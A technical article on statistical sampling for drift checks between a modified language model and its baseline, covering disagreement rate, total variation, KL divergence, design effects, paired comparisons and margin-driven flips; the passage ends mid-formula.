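# Sampling prompts and token positions to check a modified language model for drift

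## What is compared when a changed model is checked against its baseline

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, or pieces, of a text. Developers evaluate one version for accuracy, safety or both, and then usually change it by training it further, compressing it, rewriting its instructions or moving it to new serving software. A drift check compares this modified model with the earlier version, called the baseline model, to find out whether the old evaluation still applies to the model people are using. Drift is a difference between the probabilities that the two models produce from the same inputs. Nobody can compare them on every possible input, so each check uses a sample of prompts and token positions.

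### From tokens to probabilities

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position in a text the model computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary; a higher logit means a likelier token. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. For a token $i$ with logit $z_i$, the probability at temperature $T$ is

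$$P(i,T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of only three tokens, with logits 2.00, 1.78 and 0.39. At temperature 1, their probabilities are about 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. At temperature 0.5, they are about 0.59, 0.38 and 0.02, and as the temperature approaches zero, the first token's probability approaches 1. Serving software can draw the next token at random from these probabilities or always choose the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding. A log probability, or logprob, is the logarithm of a token's probability at temperature 1 (−0.69 for the first token here). The margin is the gap between the two highest logits, here 0.22. A small margin means that the top two tokens are almost equally probable at temperature 1.

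### How models change after evaluation

Fine-tuning trains a model further on new data, which changes its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, and pruning removes some of them. A new system prompt, the standing instructions an operator places before the user's text, changes the input but not the weights. New graphics processors, compilers or routing rules can also shift the model's output probabilities.

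Such changes often go unannounced. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) examined 31 commercial endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's service for one model) that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and found that 11 served different distributions from the weights Meta had released. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) queried 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. They had no ground truth to check these changes against. Two of the providers they asked declined to give details and two did not answer.

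Some changes are accidents that the provider overlooks. On August 5, 2025, a routing bug at Anthropic began sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 made this worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4. Its report *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes two more bugs from late August. One gave high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters could turn up in an answer to an English question. The other was a compiler fault that sometimes made the step that finds the most probable tokens miss the top one, but only for certain batch sizes and configurations.

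Anthropic had been running benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releasing to small groups first. It attributes the missed faults to noisy evaluations and to Claude often recovering well from isolated mistakes. Sampling was also a problem. The faults were in the serving infrastructure, so comparing the weights on a test machine would have found nothing. The drift occurred only in requests handled by the production servers, and it affected those requests unevenly. Routing was "sticky", meaning that a user who reached a wrong server tended to keep reaching it. About 30% of the people using the coding tool Claude Code in that period had at least one message misrouted, while on Amazon's Bedrock service the share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests never passed 0.18%. In early August, when 0.8% of requests were misrouted, a tester who drew 100 requests independently would have had a 45%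 chance ($0.992^{100}$) of drawing no misrouted ones.

In a later case, on April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that capped final responses at 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, one evaluation in a broader set then showed a 3% drop, and the company removed the line on April 20. The change did not affect the programming interface that other developers use to reach the same models, so anyone checking for drift there would have found none.

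### Three measures of drift

When two models generate text freely, their outputs soon differ, and from then on they are continuing different inputs. Teacher forcing avoids this by feeding both models the same fixed text, so the evaluator can compare their next-token distributions at each position. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) compares the open model Qwen3-8B with a compressed copy in this way, using answers that the original had written by greedy decoding. In a 446-token answer to a database question, the copy preferred a different token at 5 positions, an agreement of 98.9%.

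That is the simplest of the three common measures, the disagreement rate: the share of compared positions at which the two models' most probable tokens differ. The other two use the probabilities themselves. If $p(v)$ is the baseline's probability for token $v$ at some position and $q(v)$ the modified model's, then

$$\mathrm{TV}=\tfrac12\sum_v |p(v)-q(v)|,\qquad \mathrm{KL}=\sum_v p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

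Total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models assign to any set of next tokens. It ranges from 0 to 1. Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is the average log ratio of the baseline's probabilities to the modified model's, weighted by the baseline's probabilities. It has no upper limit, and it is infinite if the modified model assigns zero probability to a token that the baseline sometimes uses. Evaluators average both measures over positions.

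Suppose that the modified model turns the three-token example from 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 into 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10. The top token has changed. Total variation is half of 0.10 + 0.10 + 0, which is 0.10. KL is 0.50 × ln(0.50/0.40) + 0.40 × ln(0.40/0.50) + 0, or about 0.022. A second position, where the baseline strongly favors one token, makes a useful contrast:

| | Baseline | Modified | Top token differs | TV | KL |
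|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.40, 0.50, 0.10 | yes | 0.10 | 0.022 |
| Position 2 | 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.80, 0.12, 0.08 | no | 0.10 | 0.037 |
| Both positions | | | rate 0.50 | mean 0.10 | mean 0.030 |

Total variation is the same at both positions, but the decision changed only at the first because the baseline's margin was 0.22 there and 2.7 at the second. KL is higher at the second position, even though the decision did not change there.

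Averaged over many positions, the three measures are closely related, at least for compression. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured them on 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 open models. The disagreement rate was close to the mean total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05 and 95% of the copies between 0.89 and 1.29. When a small disturbance doubles, total variation roughly doubles but KL roughly quadruples, so disagreement grows with the square root of KL. The conversion factor varied fourfold across models and texts, which makes KL figures from different reports hard to compare. Among pairs of copies whose disagreement rates differed by at least 10%, KL was lower for the copy with more disagreement in 0.2% of pairs when model and text were the same, and in 10.8% when both could differ. When both could differ, total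 variation misordered only 1.3% of pairs. Felicio did not test ordinary fine-tuning and warns against assuming that disagreement and total variation are nearly equal there.

All three measure closeness to the baseline. None of them measures whether the modified model's answers are better or worse.

### What the evaluator can see

How much of this an evaluator can compute depends on their access to the models. An evaluator with the weights of both models (white-box access) can run teacher forcing on any text and record every probability, but storage is the practical limit. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, and *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) puts its full distribution at about 485 kilobytes per position, compared with 480 bytes for a record of the 60 most likely tokens.

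Grey-box access means that the provider returns some log probabilities along with the text. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes an API that returns the log probability of each output token and those of a limited number of likely alternatives. When Chauvin and colleagues tried 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 164 (23%) returned log probabilities, for between 5 and 20 tokens at each position. If a token is on the list in one response and absent from the next, the evaluator knows only that its log probability was no higher than the lowest one returned. The log probabilities also cover only text that the model itself generates, so the first output token after a fixed prompt is the only position where both versions are certain to have the same preceding text.

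With text alone (black-box access), the evaluator has to infer the distribution from repeated answers. Comparing greedy answers takes fewer queries, but Gao and colleagues object that this checks only the most probable tokens, while many users sample from the whole distribution. An honest provider may also cause differences by using another temperature, cutting off unlikely tokens or adding a default system prompt, usually without documenting it. *API-TAIL* (2026) argues that an audit which compares the endpoint with a single reference setup confuses these choices with a substituted model. In the setting that *API-TAIL* studies, the auditor sees only text from the endpoint but has the advertised model's weights, and can pass the returned text through a local copy with teacher forcing.

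### Three questions that need different samples

People who check for drift may want to know whether anything has changed, how much has changed, or whether the change is small enough to accept.

To check whether anything has changed, the evaluator uses a hypothesis test, starting from the assumption that the two distributions are identical and looking for evidence against it. Any prompt will do, but the most sensitive ones work best. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x", asked for one token back, and could detect changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) work with text-only access by looking for border inputs, prompts at which two or more tokens are nearly tied as the most likely next token. Prompts chosen for their sensitivity can detect a change with little sampling, but they are bad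 evidence about the size of the change on ordinary prompts.

The size of the difference between two models has to be estimated as an average over a particular set of text, such as one company's coding requests or a month of a chatbot's traffic. The sample must represent that whole set, which in practice means drawing it at random. Estimating the size of a difference can be more informative than only detecting that one exists. Gao and colleagues also estimated distances, and found that some endpoints were further from Meta's weights than they would have been if the provider had swapped in an entirely different model.

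To decide whether drift is acceptable, the evaluator sets a tolerance before running the comparison, such as a disagreement rate of at most 2%. Accepting the modified model then requires a random sample large enough to rule out drift above that tolerance. A test for any change lacks this requirement, so a model can appear to pass because the sample is too small to reveal its drift. For example, a model that disagrees with its baseline at 5% of positions would show no disagreement in 20 independent positions about 36% of the time.

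### Terms from survey sampling

The vocabulary statisticians use for reasoning from a sample to a whole also applies to language models. Statistics Canada's *3.5 Estimation* uses the example of a high school with 100 final-year students. The school wants to know how many of them have applied to science programs but has time to ask only 25.

The population is the 100 students. The frame is the list from which the school draws names, such as its enrollment register. A student missing from the register can never enter the sample, which is why Statistics Canada's *Survey Methods and Practices* states that the frame ultimately defines the population a survey covers, even if its designers intended a different one. The sampling unit is what the school draws, here one student. If the school draws 25 names at random, each student has an inclusion probability of 25/100, or 1/4, and each student in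 the sample represents four students.

Say that 10 of the 25 have applied to science programs. The estimated total is 4 × 10 = 40 students, and the estimated share is 40%. The rule that turns the sample into that figure is the estimator. Another draw of 25 names would probably have given a somewhat different figure, and the standard error measures how large such differences typically are. For this design the usual formula gives

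$$\sqrt{\left(1-\tfrac{25}{100}\right)\times\frac{0.4\times0.6}{25-1}}\approx 0.087$$

or about 9 percentage points. The first factor reduces the error because the school has already asked a quarter of the population. The formula is valid only because the school knows each student's inclusion probability. Had it asked whoever was in the cafeteria, it could still have computed a percentage, but not how far that percentage was likely to be off.

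A check for drift estimates the disagreement rate or the mean total variation across positions in text. Evaluators rarely draw positions one by one. They draw prompts and compare many positions in each, so the sampling unit is the prompt even though the result is about positions. Common practice is less strict about sampling. The standard procedure in llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models locally, reports KL divergence and top-token agreement on a fixed text. *Shifter Quantization* (2026) applies it to 147,900 positions from 580 passages of WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Because these positions were not drawn from the prompts that a deployed model receives, a standard error computed from them cannot describe drift on those prompts.

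## Defining the population and drawing a random sample of prompts and positions

An estimate of drift is an average over a population of positions, so the evaluator has to define that population before sampling from it. That means deciding whose prompts to use, whose text to compare the models on, and whether a long response should count more than a short one.

### Whose prompts

Prompts can come from real traffic, a public benchmark or a test suite that the evaluator declares in advance. A random sample of last month's requests supports a claim about last month's users, but the sampling frame is the provider's log, which may leave out customers who opted out of storage. The population also includes the settings under which the model answered: the system prompt, the temperature, whether the model reasoned before answering, and the servers. Anthropic's 2025 misrouting bug affected some routes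 far more than others, so a frame limited to one route could have missed most of it.

Benchmarks are easier to get, but their makers rarely draw them at random. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on the 100 newest free problems from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises. They point out that these are all the free problems from one short period, not a random sample of coding problems in general. If the evaluator runs every prompt in a declared suite, the choice of prompts adds no sampling error, but the result applies only to those prompts.

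The correct error bars for the same data depend on whether the conclusion is about new problems or only the problems tested. Zhou and colleagues ran each problem five times and kept 99 problems, which makes 495 runs per model for each of their two prompt templates. Treating these as 495 independent trials gives an interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems, because most of the uncertainty there comes from which problems were in the set. The same interval is about twice as wide as it should be for the 99 problems themselves.

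The choice of prompts also limits which changes an evaluator can detect. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, compared Llama 2 7B with a copy that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. On 135 groups of prompts about personality and values, none of the differences they proposed passed their statistical test. On 50 groups of prompts that ask for a completion about a named person or thing, an average of 10 passed, and the modified copy more often left blanks or got facts wrong.

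### Whose text supplies the positions

Most of the positions that matter lie in the response, which can be written by a person or by a model. Human text lets every model score exactly the same tokens. It also works for base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions and which, in Felicio's experiments, got stuck in loops under greedy decoding. But neither model would have written the human text, and this affects the measurements. In those experiments, the disagreement rate divided by the square root of KL had a median of 0.46 on real Wikipedia text and 0.33 on continuations written by the models.

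When the original model writes the text, the evaluator compares the two models in contexts the original model tends to produce. This is the usual form of teacher forcing, and *DivMerge* (2025) notes that the other model needs only a single pass over each finished answer. The evaluator can also use text from the modified model, which is closer to what users will now receive.

The source of the text determines which direction of KL describes whole responses. Let $P(y)$ and $Q(y)$ be the probabilities that the baseline and the modified model give to a complete response $y$ to some prompt. Each is a product of next-token probabilities, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum over positions:

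$$\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}=\sum_t \ln\frac{p_t(y_t)}{q_t(y_t)}$$

Here $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the two models' next-token distributions after the first $t-1$ tokens of $y$. Averaging over responses sampled from the baseline gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q_t)$$

Text sampled from the baseline therefore pairs with the KL defined in section 1, which is weighted by the baseline's probabilities, and text sampled from the modified model pairs with the reverse, $\mathrm{KL}(q_t\,\|\,p_t)$. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) uses the second pairing to train a model, summing the reverse KL along text that the model itself writes. An evaluator can still compute either direction on any text, and *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) treats the source of the text and the direction at each position as separate choices. But if the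 pair is mismatched, or the text is human-written or greedily decoded, the sum does not equal the divergence between the two models' distributions over whole responses.

Suppose the baseline starts an answer with an advertisement once in 1,000 times, and the modified model does so once in 20. At that first position, KL weighted by the baseline is 0.046 and KL weighted by the modified model is 0.148. Only one baseline response in 1,000 contains the advertisement, so a sample of baseline text will rarely include the later positions where the new behavior continues. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) notes that reverse KL misses whatever the reference model does that the other model never does, so a sample of text from the modified model could fail to reveal a behavior that the modification removed. An evaluator who wants to detect both added and removed behaviors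 needs text from both models and should report the two figures separately.

If each model writes its own response, positions are comparable only up to the first differing token, because the models are continuing different texts after that. In *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, the compressed copy preferred a different token at 124 of 6,531 positions across 15 prompts, or 1.9%. If those positions were independent, the first difference would come early, after about 53 tokens on average, and only about one 512-token response in 18,000 would have no differences.

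The position of the first differing token is still a valid measurement, though it yields one observation per prompt, however long the response. *Divergent Token Metrics* (2023) proposed it for compressed models, alongside the share of divergent tokens. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) used it to compare serving programs and found that responses diverged much earlier on hard benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

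### Counting prompts or positions equally

Responses differ in length, and so an average over positions is not an average over prompts. Take one short response and one long one:

| | Positions compared | Disagreements | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Prompt B | 480 | 6 | 1.25% |
| Every position counts equally | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| Every prompt counts equally | | | 10.6% |

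With a tolerance of 5%, this model passes under the first weighting and fails under the second. Both results are valid, since the 2% describes the tokens the service produces and the 10.6% describes the average request. If short answers are mostly yes-or-no decisions, they will barely affect a position-weighted rate. Sometimes the choice of weighting makes little difference. In the 15-prompt comparison of compressed Qwen3-8B, pooled agreement was 98.1% and the median prompt's agreement was 98.2%. The evaluator cannot know this beforehand, so the definition of the population should include both the weighting and the tolerance.

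The way of drawing positions can also change the weighting by accident. If the evaluator takes 20 random positions from every response, each position in A is certain to enter the sample and each position in B has a chance of 1 in 24. A plain average of the 40 sampled positions then counts the prompts equally. To estimate the rate per position, the evaluator has to give each sampled position from B a weight of 24. (Known inclusion probabilities also make it possible to sample uncertain positions more heavily on purpose.)

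Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this kind of bias on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks from 12 code repositories of very different sizes. Picking repositories with equal probability and then tasks within them gave an average score that differed by 3 to 4 percentage points from the average over all 500 tasks.

### When sampling positions saves anything

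A teacher-forced pass computes the distributions at every position at once, so when the weights of both models are available, leaving positions out saves almost no computation. It saves time or money only when each position must be processed or paid for separately.

Each sampled position can add a separate API charge. If an API returns log probabilities only for text that the model generates, the evaluator needs one request per position, each ending partway through the fixed response, and the API must accept unfinished responses. Saving the outputs can also take a lot of storage. According to llama.cpp's documentation page *Perplexity*, saving the original model's outputs on the WikiText-2 test set takes 11 GiB for Llama 2 and 37 GiB for Llama 3, which has a larger vocabulary. To save space, the evaluator can run both models side by side and keep only the drift measures, or store only the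 most likely tokens. Felicio kept the top 64 tokens and combined the rest; using the full vocabulary would have raised KL by a median of 0.3% and total variation by 0.1%.

Human review is harder to scale. If people have to read each disagreement and decide whether it changes the meaning, they may be able to check only a few hundred positions. Felicio's measures cover only the single token and do not show how a changed token affects the rest of the answer. An evaluator can find out by letting a model continue from the changed position, but doing so at every position of 1,000 responses with 500 tokens each would take 500,000 continuations. Sampling five random positions per response would take only 5,000.

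### Simple random, cluster and two-stage sampling

Suppose the population is 50,000 responses of 500 tokens each, or 25 million positions, and the evaluator wants to sample 20,000 positions. In simple random sampling, every set of 20,000 positions is equally likely to be chosen. The sample would be spread over about 16,500 responses, all of which both models would have to process. Cluster sampling draws whole responses and uses every position in them, so 40 responses would be enough. Two-stage sampling draws responses first and then some positions within each, such as 100 positions from each of 200 responses or 20 from each of 1,000.

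Live traffic has no finished list to draw from, so an evaluator can include each request with a fixed probability as it arrives. Davy, Clémençon and Laclau (2026), in *Doing well with less! On Sampling Techniques for Empirical Pairwise Loss Estimation/Minimization*, define this as Poisson sampling, in which draws are independent and the sample size is random. If each of 100,000 requests has a 1% chance of inclusion, the expected sample is 1,000 prompts, with a standard deviation of about 31.

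These designs produce the same number of positions but different amounts of information. Positions in one response share a topic, a language, a format and much of their preceding text. A modification that damages answers about medicine will cause disagreements throughout the medical answers and few elsewhere, so the first few positions in a medical answer partly predict the rest.

Felicio saw this clustering indirectly in speculative decoding. In each round, a fast draft model proposes several tokens, and the main model keeps those before the first disagreement. For all 43 pairs of models, a calculation that assumed the rounds were independent overestimated how many tokens the main model would keep, by a little over 2 percentage points on average, because the disagreements came in clusters.

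### The design effect

Let the evaluator draw $n$ prompts and compare $m$ positions in each. Write $\sigma^2$ for the variance of the drift measure from one position to another, and $\rho$ for the correlation between two positions in the same response. The mean for one prompt adds up $m$ positions and divides by $m$. Its variance contains $m$ terms of size $\sigma^2$ and $m(m-1)$ covariances of size $\rho\sigma^2$:

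$$\frac{m\sigma^2+m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2}{m^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,[1+(m-1)\rho]$$

Averaging over $n$ independent prompts divides this by $n$:

$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac{\sigma^2}{nm}\,[1+(m-1)\rho]$$

Without the bracket, this would be the variance for $nm$ independent positions. The bracket is the design effect, and dividing $nm$ by it gives the number of independent positions that the sample is worth. The table works this out for $\rho=0.05$, with standard errors for a disagreement rate of 2%:

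| Prompts × positions | Total positions | Design effect | Worth, in independent positions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 × 1 | 20,000 | 1 | 20,000 | 0.10 points |
| 1,000 × 20 | 20,000 | 1.95 | about 10,260 | 0.14 points |
| 200 × 100 | 20,000 | 5.95 | about 3,360 | 0.24 points |
| 200 × 500 | 100,000 | 25.95 | about 3,850 | 0.23 points |

The last row has five times as many positions as the row above it but is hardly more precise. No matter how many positions the evaluator samples from 200 prompts, they can never give more precision than $200/0.05=4{,}000$ independent positions. The same limit applies to repeated ratings. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) collected ten ratings of each item from language models and found that the ten were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings, because $\rho$ was between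 0.50 and 0.93.

Common tools omit the bracketed factor. For example, llama.cpp computes its uncertainty from the spread of individual tokens. In the WikiText-2 comparison in section 1, with 147,900 positions from 580 passages, a $\rho$ of only 0.05 would make the true standard error 3.7 times llama.cpp's figure. Accuracy evaluations have the same problem. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) computed standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. The standard error was 0.44 when the questions were treated as independent and 1.34 after allowing for the shared passages. On another reading test, RACE-H, the correction increased the standard error by only 10%, so the correction for one data set is a poor guide to the correction for another.

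Prompts can form clusters too. GSM-Symbolic is a set of school mathematics problems generated from templates by changing the names and numbers. Qiu estimated $\rho$ between problems from the same template at 0.74. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 when they came from 10. With 10 templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. For tasks from the same repository in SWE-bench, $\rho$ was about 0.037. These estimates are for correct answers, so the evaluator needs a pilot sample to estimate $\rho$ for token-level drift. This value may well differ between a compressed model and a fine-tuned one.

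The remedy is to compute the standard error from the largest units that the evaluator drew independently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions and keeps their paraphrases together. In traffic, the unit may have to be the user, since people send related requests and, as in the Anthropic case, can be routed repeatedly to the same faulty server. This method requires a fair number of units. When Qiu resampled whole repositories, nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one.

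For a small population the formula needs a correction. If it holds $N$ prompts with $M$ positions each, the two-stage variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}=\left(1-\frac nN\right)\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n}+\left(1-\frac mM\right)\frac{\sigma_w^2}{nm}$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between prompts, $\sigma_w^2$ the variance between positions within a prompt, and $\rho=\sigma_b^2/(\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2)$. Taking every position makes the second term zero, and what remains depends on the number of prompts alone. For a month of traffic, $n/N$ is close to zero and the correction to the first term vanishes. For a suite of 300 prompts from which the evaluator draws 150, it halves that term. Qiu's predictions of how much precision a clustered design would lose were off by 13–21% on GSM-Symbolic and 25–35% on SWE-bench without such corrections. With them, the typical error was a few percent, except when all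 the tasks came from one repository.

### More prompts or more repeats

An evaluator who sees only sampled text has another source of noise, because the same model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose that each response gets a score, such as 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and that the evaluator draws $K$ responses to each of $n$ prompts. Miller and Zhou and colleagues use the same formula for the variance of the average:

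$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac1n\left(\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_r^2}{K}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between the prompts' true averages, and $\sigma_r^2$ is the average variance among repeated responses to one prompt. Adding repeats shrinks only the second term, while adding prompts shrinks both. With a fixed number of responses $B=nK$, the estimate's variance is $(K\sigma_b^2+\sigma_r^2)/B$, which grows with $K$, so one response per prompt is best if new prompts take no extra effort to obtain.

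In Miller's example, the prompts' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so $\sigma_b^2=1/12$ and $\sigma_r^2=1/6$. With a budget of 1,000 responses, the standard error is 1.6 points for 1,000 prompts answered once each and 2.2 points for 250 prompts answered four times each. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found the same pattern on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Asking everything three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of using the budget for new questions first, then for new wordings once the questions ran out.

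New prompts do cost something if somebody has to write and check them. If a prompt costs $c_p$ and a response $c_r$, Zhou and colleagues' optimum is

$$K^*=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_b^2}\cdot\frac{c_p}{c_r}}$$

On their coding problems the ratio of the two variances was about 0.28, so repeats became worthwhile once adding a problem took more than about 3.5 times the resources of generating a response. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the median model's interval by only 14%, because the models got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems. The runs used a temperature of 0.3, and repeats would probably have helped more at a higher temperature. The same formula gives the best number of positions per prompt in two-stage sampling, with $\sigma_w^2$ in place of $\sigma_r^2$. At $\rho=0.05$ the variance ratio is 19, and if a new prompt takes 20 times the resources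 of another position in an old one, the best number is about 19 positions per prompt.

A few repeats are useful even when they add little precision, because without them the evaluator cannot separate the two variances. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) consider 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each, and aim to estimate the average over all 4,400 runs. One run per task can give exactly the right average, but it cannot show whether the other four would have agreed. They ran every task once and a random 220 tasks a second time, for 1,100 runs in total, and used the disagreements within those pairs to set the interval. The interval was narrower than with uniform sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, by a median of 30.6%.

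If the evaluator has access to probabilities, a teacher-forced pass gives the whole next-token distribution, so $\sigma_r^2$ is zero apart from numerical noise in the hardware. Lowering the temperature is a bad substitute. Miller shows that it can turn variance between responses into variance between prompts, which repeating the same prompts cannot reduce. In a drift check, it also changes the distributions that the evaluator is trying to compare.

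### The same prompts for both models

Disagreement rate, total variation and KL already compare the two models on identical text. For a difference in scores, such as a refusal rate, the evaluator can choose between giving both models the same prompts and drawing a separate sample for each. Using the same prompts is almost always better. The variance of a difference between scores $A$ and $B$ over $n$ prompts is

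$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)}{n}$$

and with separate samples the covariance is zero. A modified model usually finds the same prompts easy or hard as its baseline did, so the covariance is large and positive. With equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance. (Miller's worked example puts the reduction at a third, but the formula above, which is also Miller's, gives a half.)

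Suppose the baseline refuses 100 of 1,000 prompts and the modified model refuses 120. If each model received a separate sample of prompts, the difference of 2 percentage points has a standard error of 1.4 points and could easily be due to chance. If both models received the same prompts, and the modified model refused 25 that the baseline answered and answered 5 that the baseline refused, the standard error is 0.54 points and the difference is clear.

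For models this similar, pairing can make an enormous difference. The llama.cpp documentation gives the perplexity of Llama 3 8B, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, as 6.233 ± 0.038, and that of a 6-bit copy as 6.253 ± 0.038. From those figures nobody could tell the two apart. The paired difference on the same text is 0.0217 ± 0.0019, with an error 29 times smaller than separate samples would give. (All of these errors treat tokens as independent, so they are probably too small.)

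Pairing also makes repeated answers more useful. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) found that once two models answer the same questions, the noise from sampling their answers is usually greater than the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest reliably detectable difference between typical pairs of models was 11 points when each model was analyzed separately. Pairing alone or averaging over repeated answers alone reduced it to 8 points, and doing both reduced it to 2–4. Zhou and colleagues' result seems to be the opposite because they measured how well repeats pin down a single model's score. When a model is compared with a lightly changed copy, most of the variation between prompts cancels, but the randomness of the answers remains. Adding prompts is still better than repeating them if new prompts are freely available,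 but when the set is fixed, as with HumanEval, repeats are the only remaining way to reduce the noise in a paired comparison.

### Separate prompts for finding and confirming a difference

Evaluators often look through the results for the topic, language or type of question where a modified model seems to have changed most. Some topic will always show the largest difference, even when the model hasn't changed. If someone runs independent tests on 50 topics, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm on an unchanged model is 92%. Retesting the topic with the largest difference on the same prompts can't confirm the change, because the topic was picked for its results on those prompts. Picking it this way also tends to make the measured difference too large, even when the change is real.

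Pope and colleagues avoid this by splitting each group of related prompts into two parts before they search, one for constructing hypotheses and one for validating them. A language model reads about 20 pairs of responses from the first part and describes how the two models differ. A second language model receives that description with a prompt and a response from the second part, without being told which model wrote the response, and scores how well the response fits one model or the other. The hypothesis passes if the scores separate the two models better than chance would. Because they can test 135 hypotheses at once, they also apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of false findings among those that pass to 5%.

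The discovery and validation sets are split by prompt rather than by response, so all responses to one prompt fall in the same set. Two responses to the same prompt can be nearly identical, and putting one in each set would make the validation partly repeat the discovery. For token-level drift, splitting by prompt rules out finding a pattern at the odd-numbered positions of a response and confirming it at the even-numbered ones.

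Even a split by prompt can leak if the prompts share a source. Qiu first split the GSM-Symbolic templates separately at each difficulty level, then noticed that 28 to 37 of the original questions behind the pilot templates also appeared in the held-out set at another level. Splitting by original question hardly changed the results for single attempts, but it lowered the estimated $\rho$ for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts from 0.42 to 0.28.

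Prompts used to search for drift can come from anywhere, including a list of known problem areas, but prompts used to confirm it must be a fresh random sample from the population the claim is about. If the search suggests that the modified model has become worse at Portuguese legal questions, the evaluator needs a new random sample of those questions to confirm the decline, and a sample of all traffic to find out how much it matters overall.

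## How low-confidence positions affect observed disagreement

A random sample gives a fair estimate of the disagreement rate in its population, but that rate depends on both how far the modification moved the model's logits and how many of the sampled positions had nearly tied top tokens in the baseline. If two services run the same modified model, the one whose prompts produce more of these near-ties will show more disagreement.

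### When the top token changes

Suppose that at some position the baseline's highest logit is $z_1$ and its second highest is $z_2$, so the margin is $g=z_1-z_2$. The modification adds $d_1$ to the first logit and $d_2$ to the second. The runner-up overtakes the top token if

$$d_2-d_1>g$$

Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the top token. A token ranked third or lower can also become the top token if its logit rises, relative to the top token's, by more than the gap between them. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) states this condition for the whole vocabulary. Such changes are less common than switches to the runner-up, which accounted for a median of 87% of the changes in Felicio's compressed models when mean KL was below 0.25.

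The margin is also the difference between the top two log probabilities, so an evaluator can compute it without the logits.

To predict how often the top token changes (a flip, for short), assume that the change in the logit difference follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, whatever the margin. Then

$$P(\text{flip at margin } g)=\Phi(-g/\sigma)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. The table compares two modifications, one of which moves the logits 20% further than the other:

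| Margin | Flip chance, σ = 0.20 | Flip chance, σ = 0.24 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 30.9% | 33.8% | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 15.9% | 20.2% | 1.3 |
| 0.4 | 2.3% | 4.8% | 2.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.13% | 0.62% | 4.6 |

Two samples of 10,000 positions show the effect when σ = 0.2. In each, some positions have a margin of 0.1 and the rest are far from a tie. The first sample has 200 positions (2%) with the 0.1 margin. About 62 of them flip, so the disagreement rate is 0.6%. The second has 1,500 such positions (15%). About 463 of them flip, so the rate is 4.6%. With a tolerance of 2%, the same modification passes on the first sample and fails on the second.

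Real margins are spread out rather than sitting at one value. If $\rho(g)$ is the density of margins in the sampled text, then

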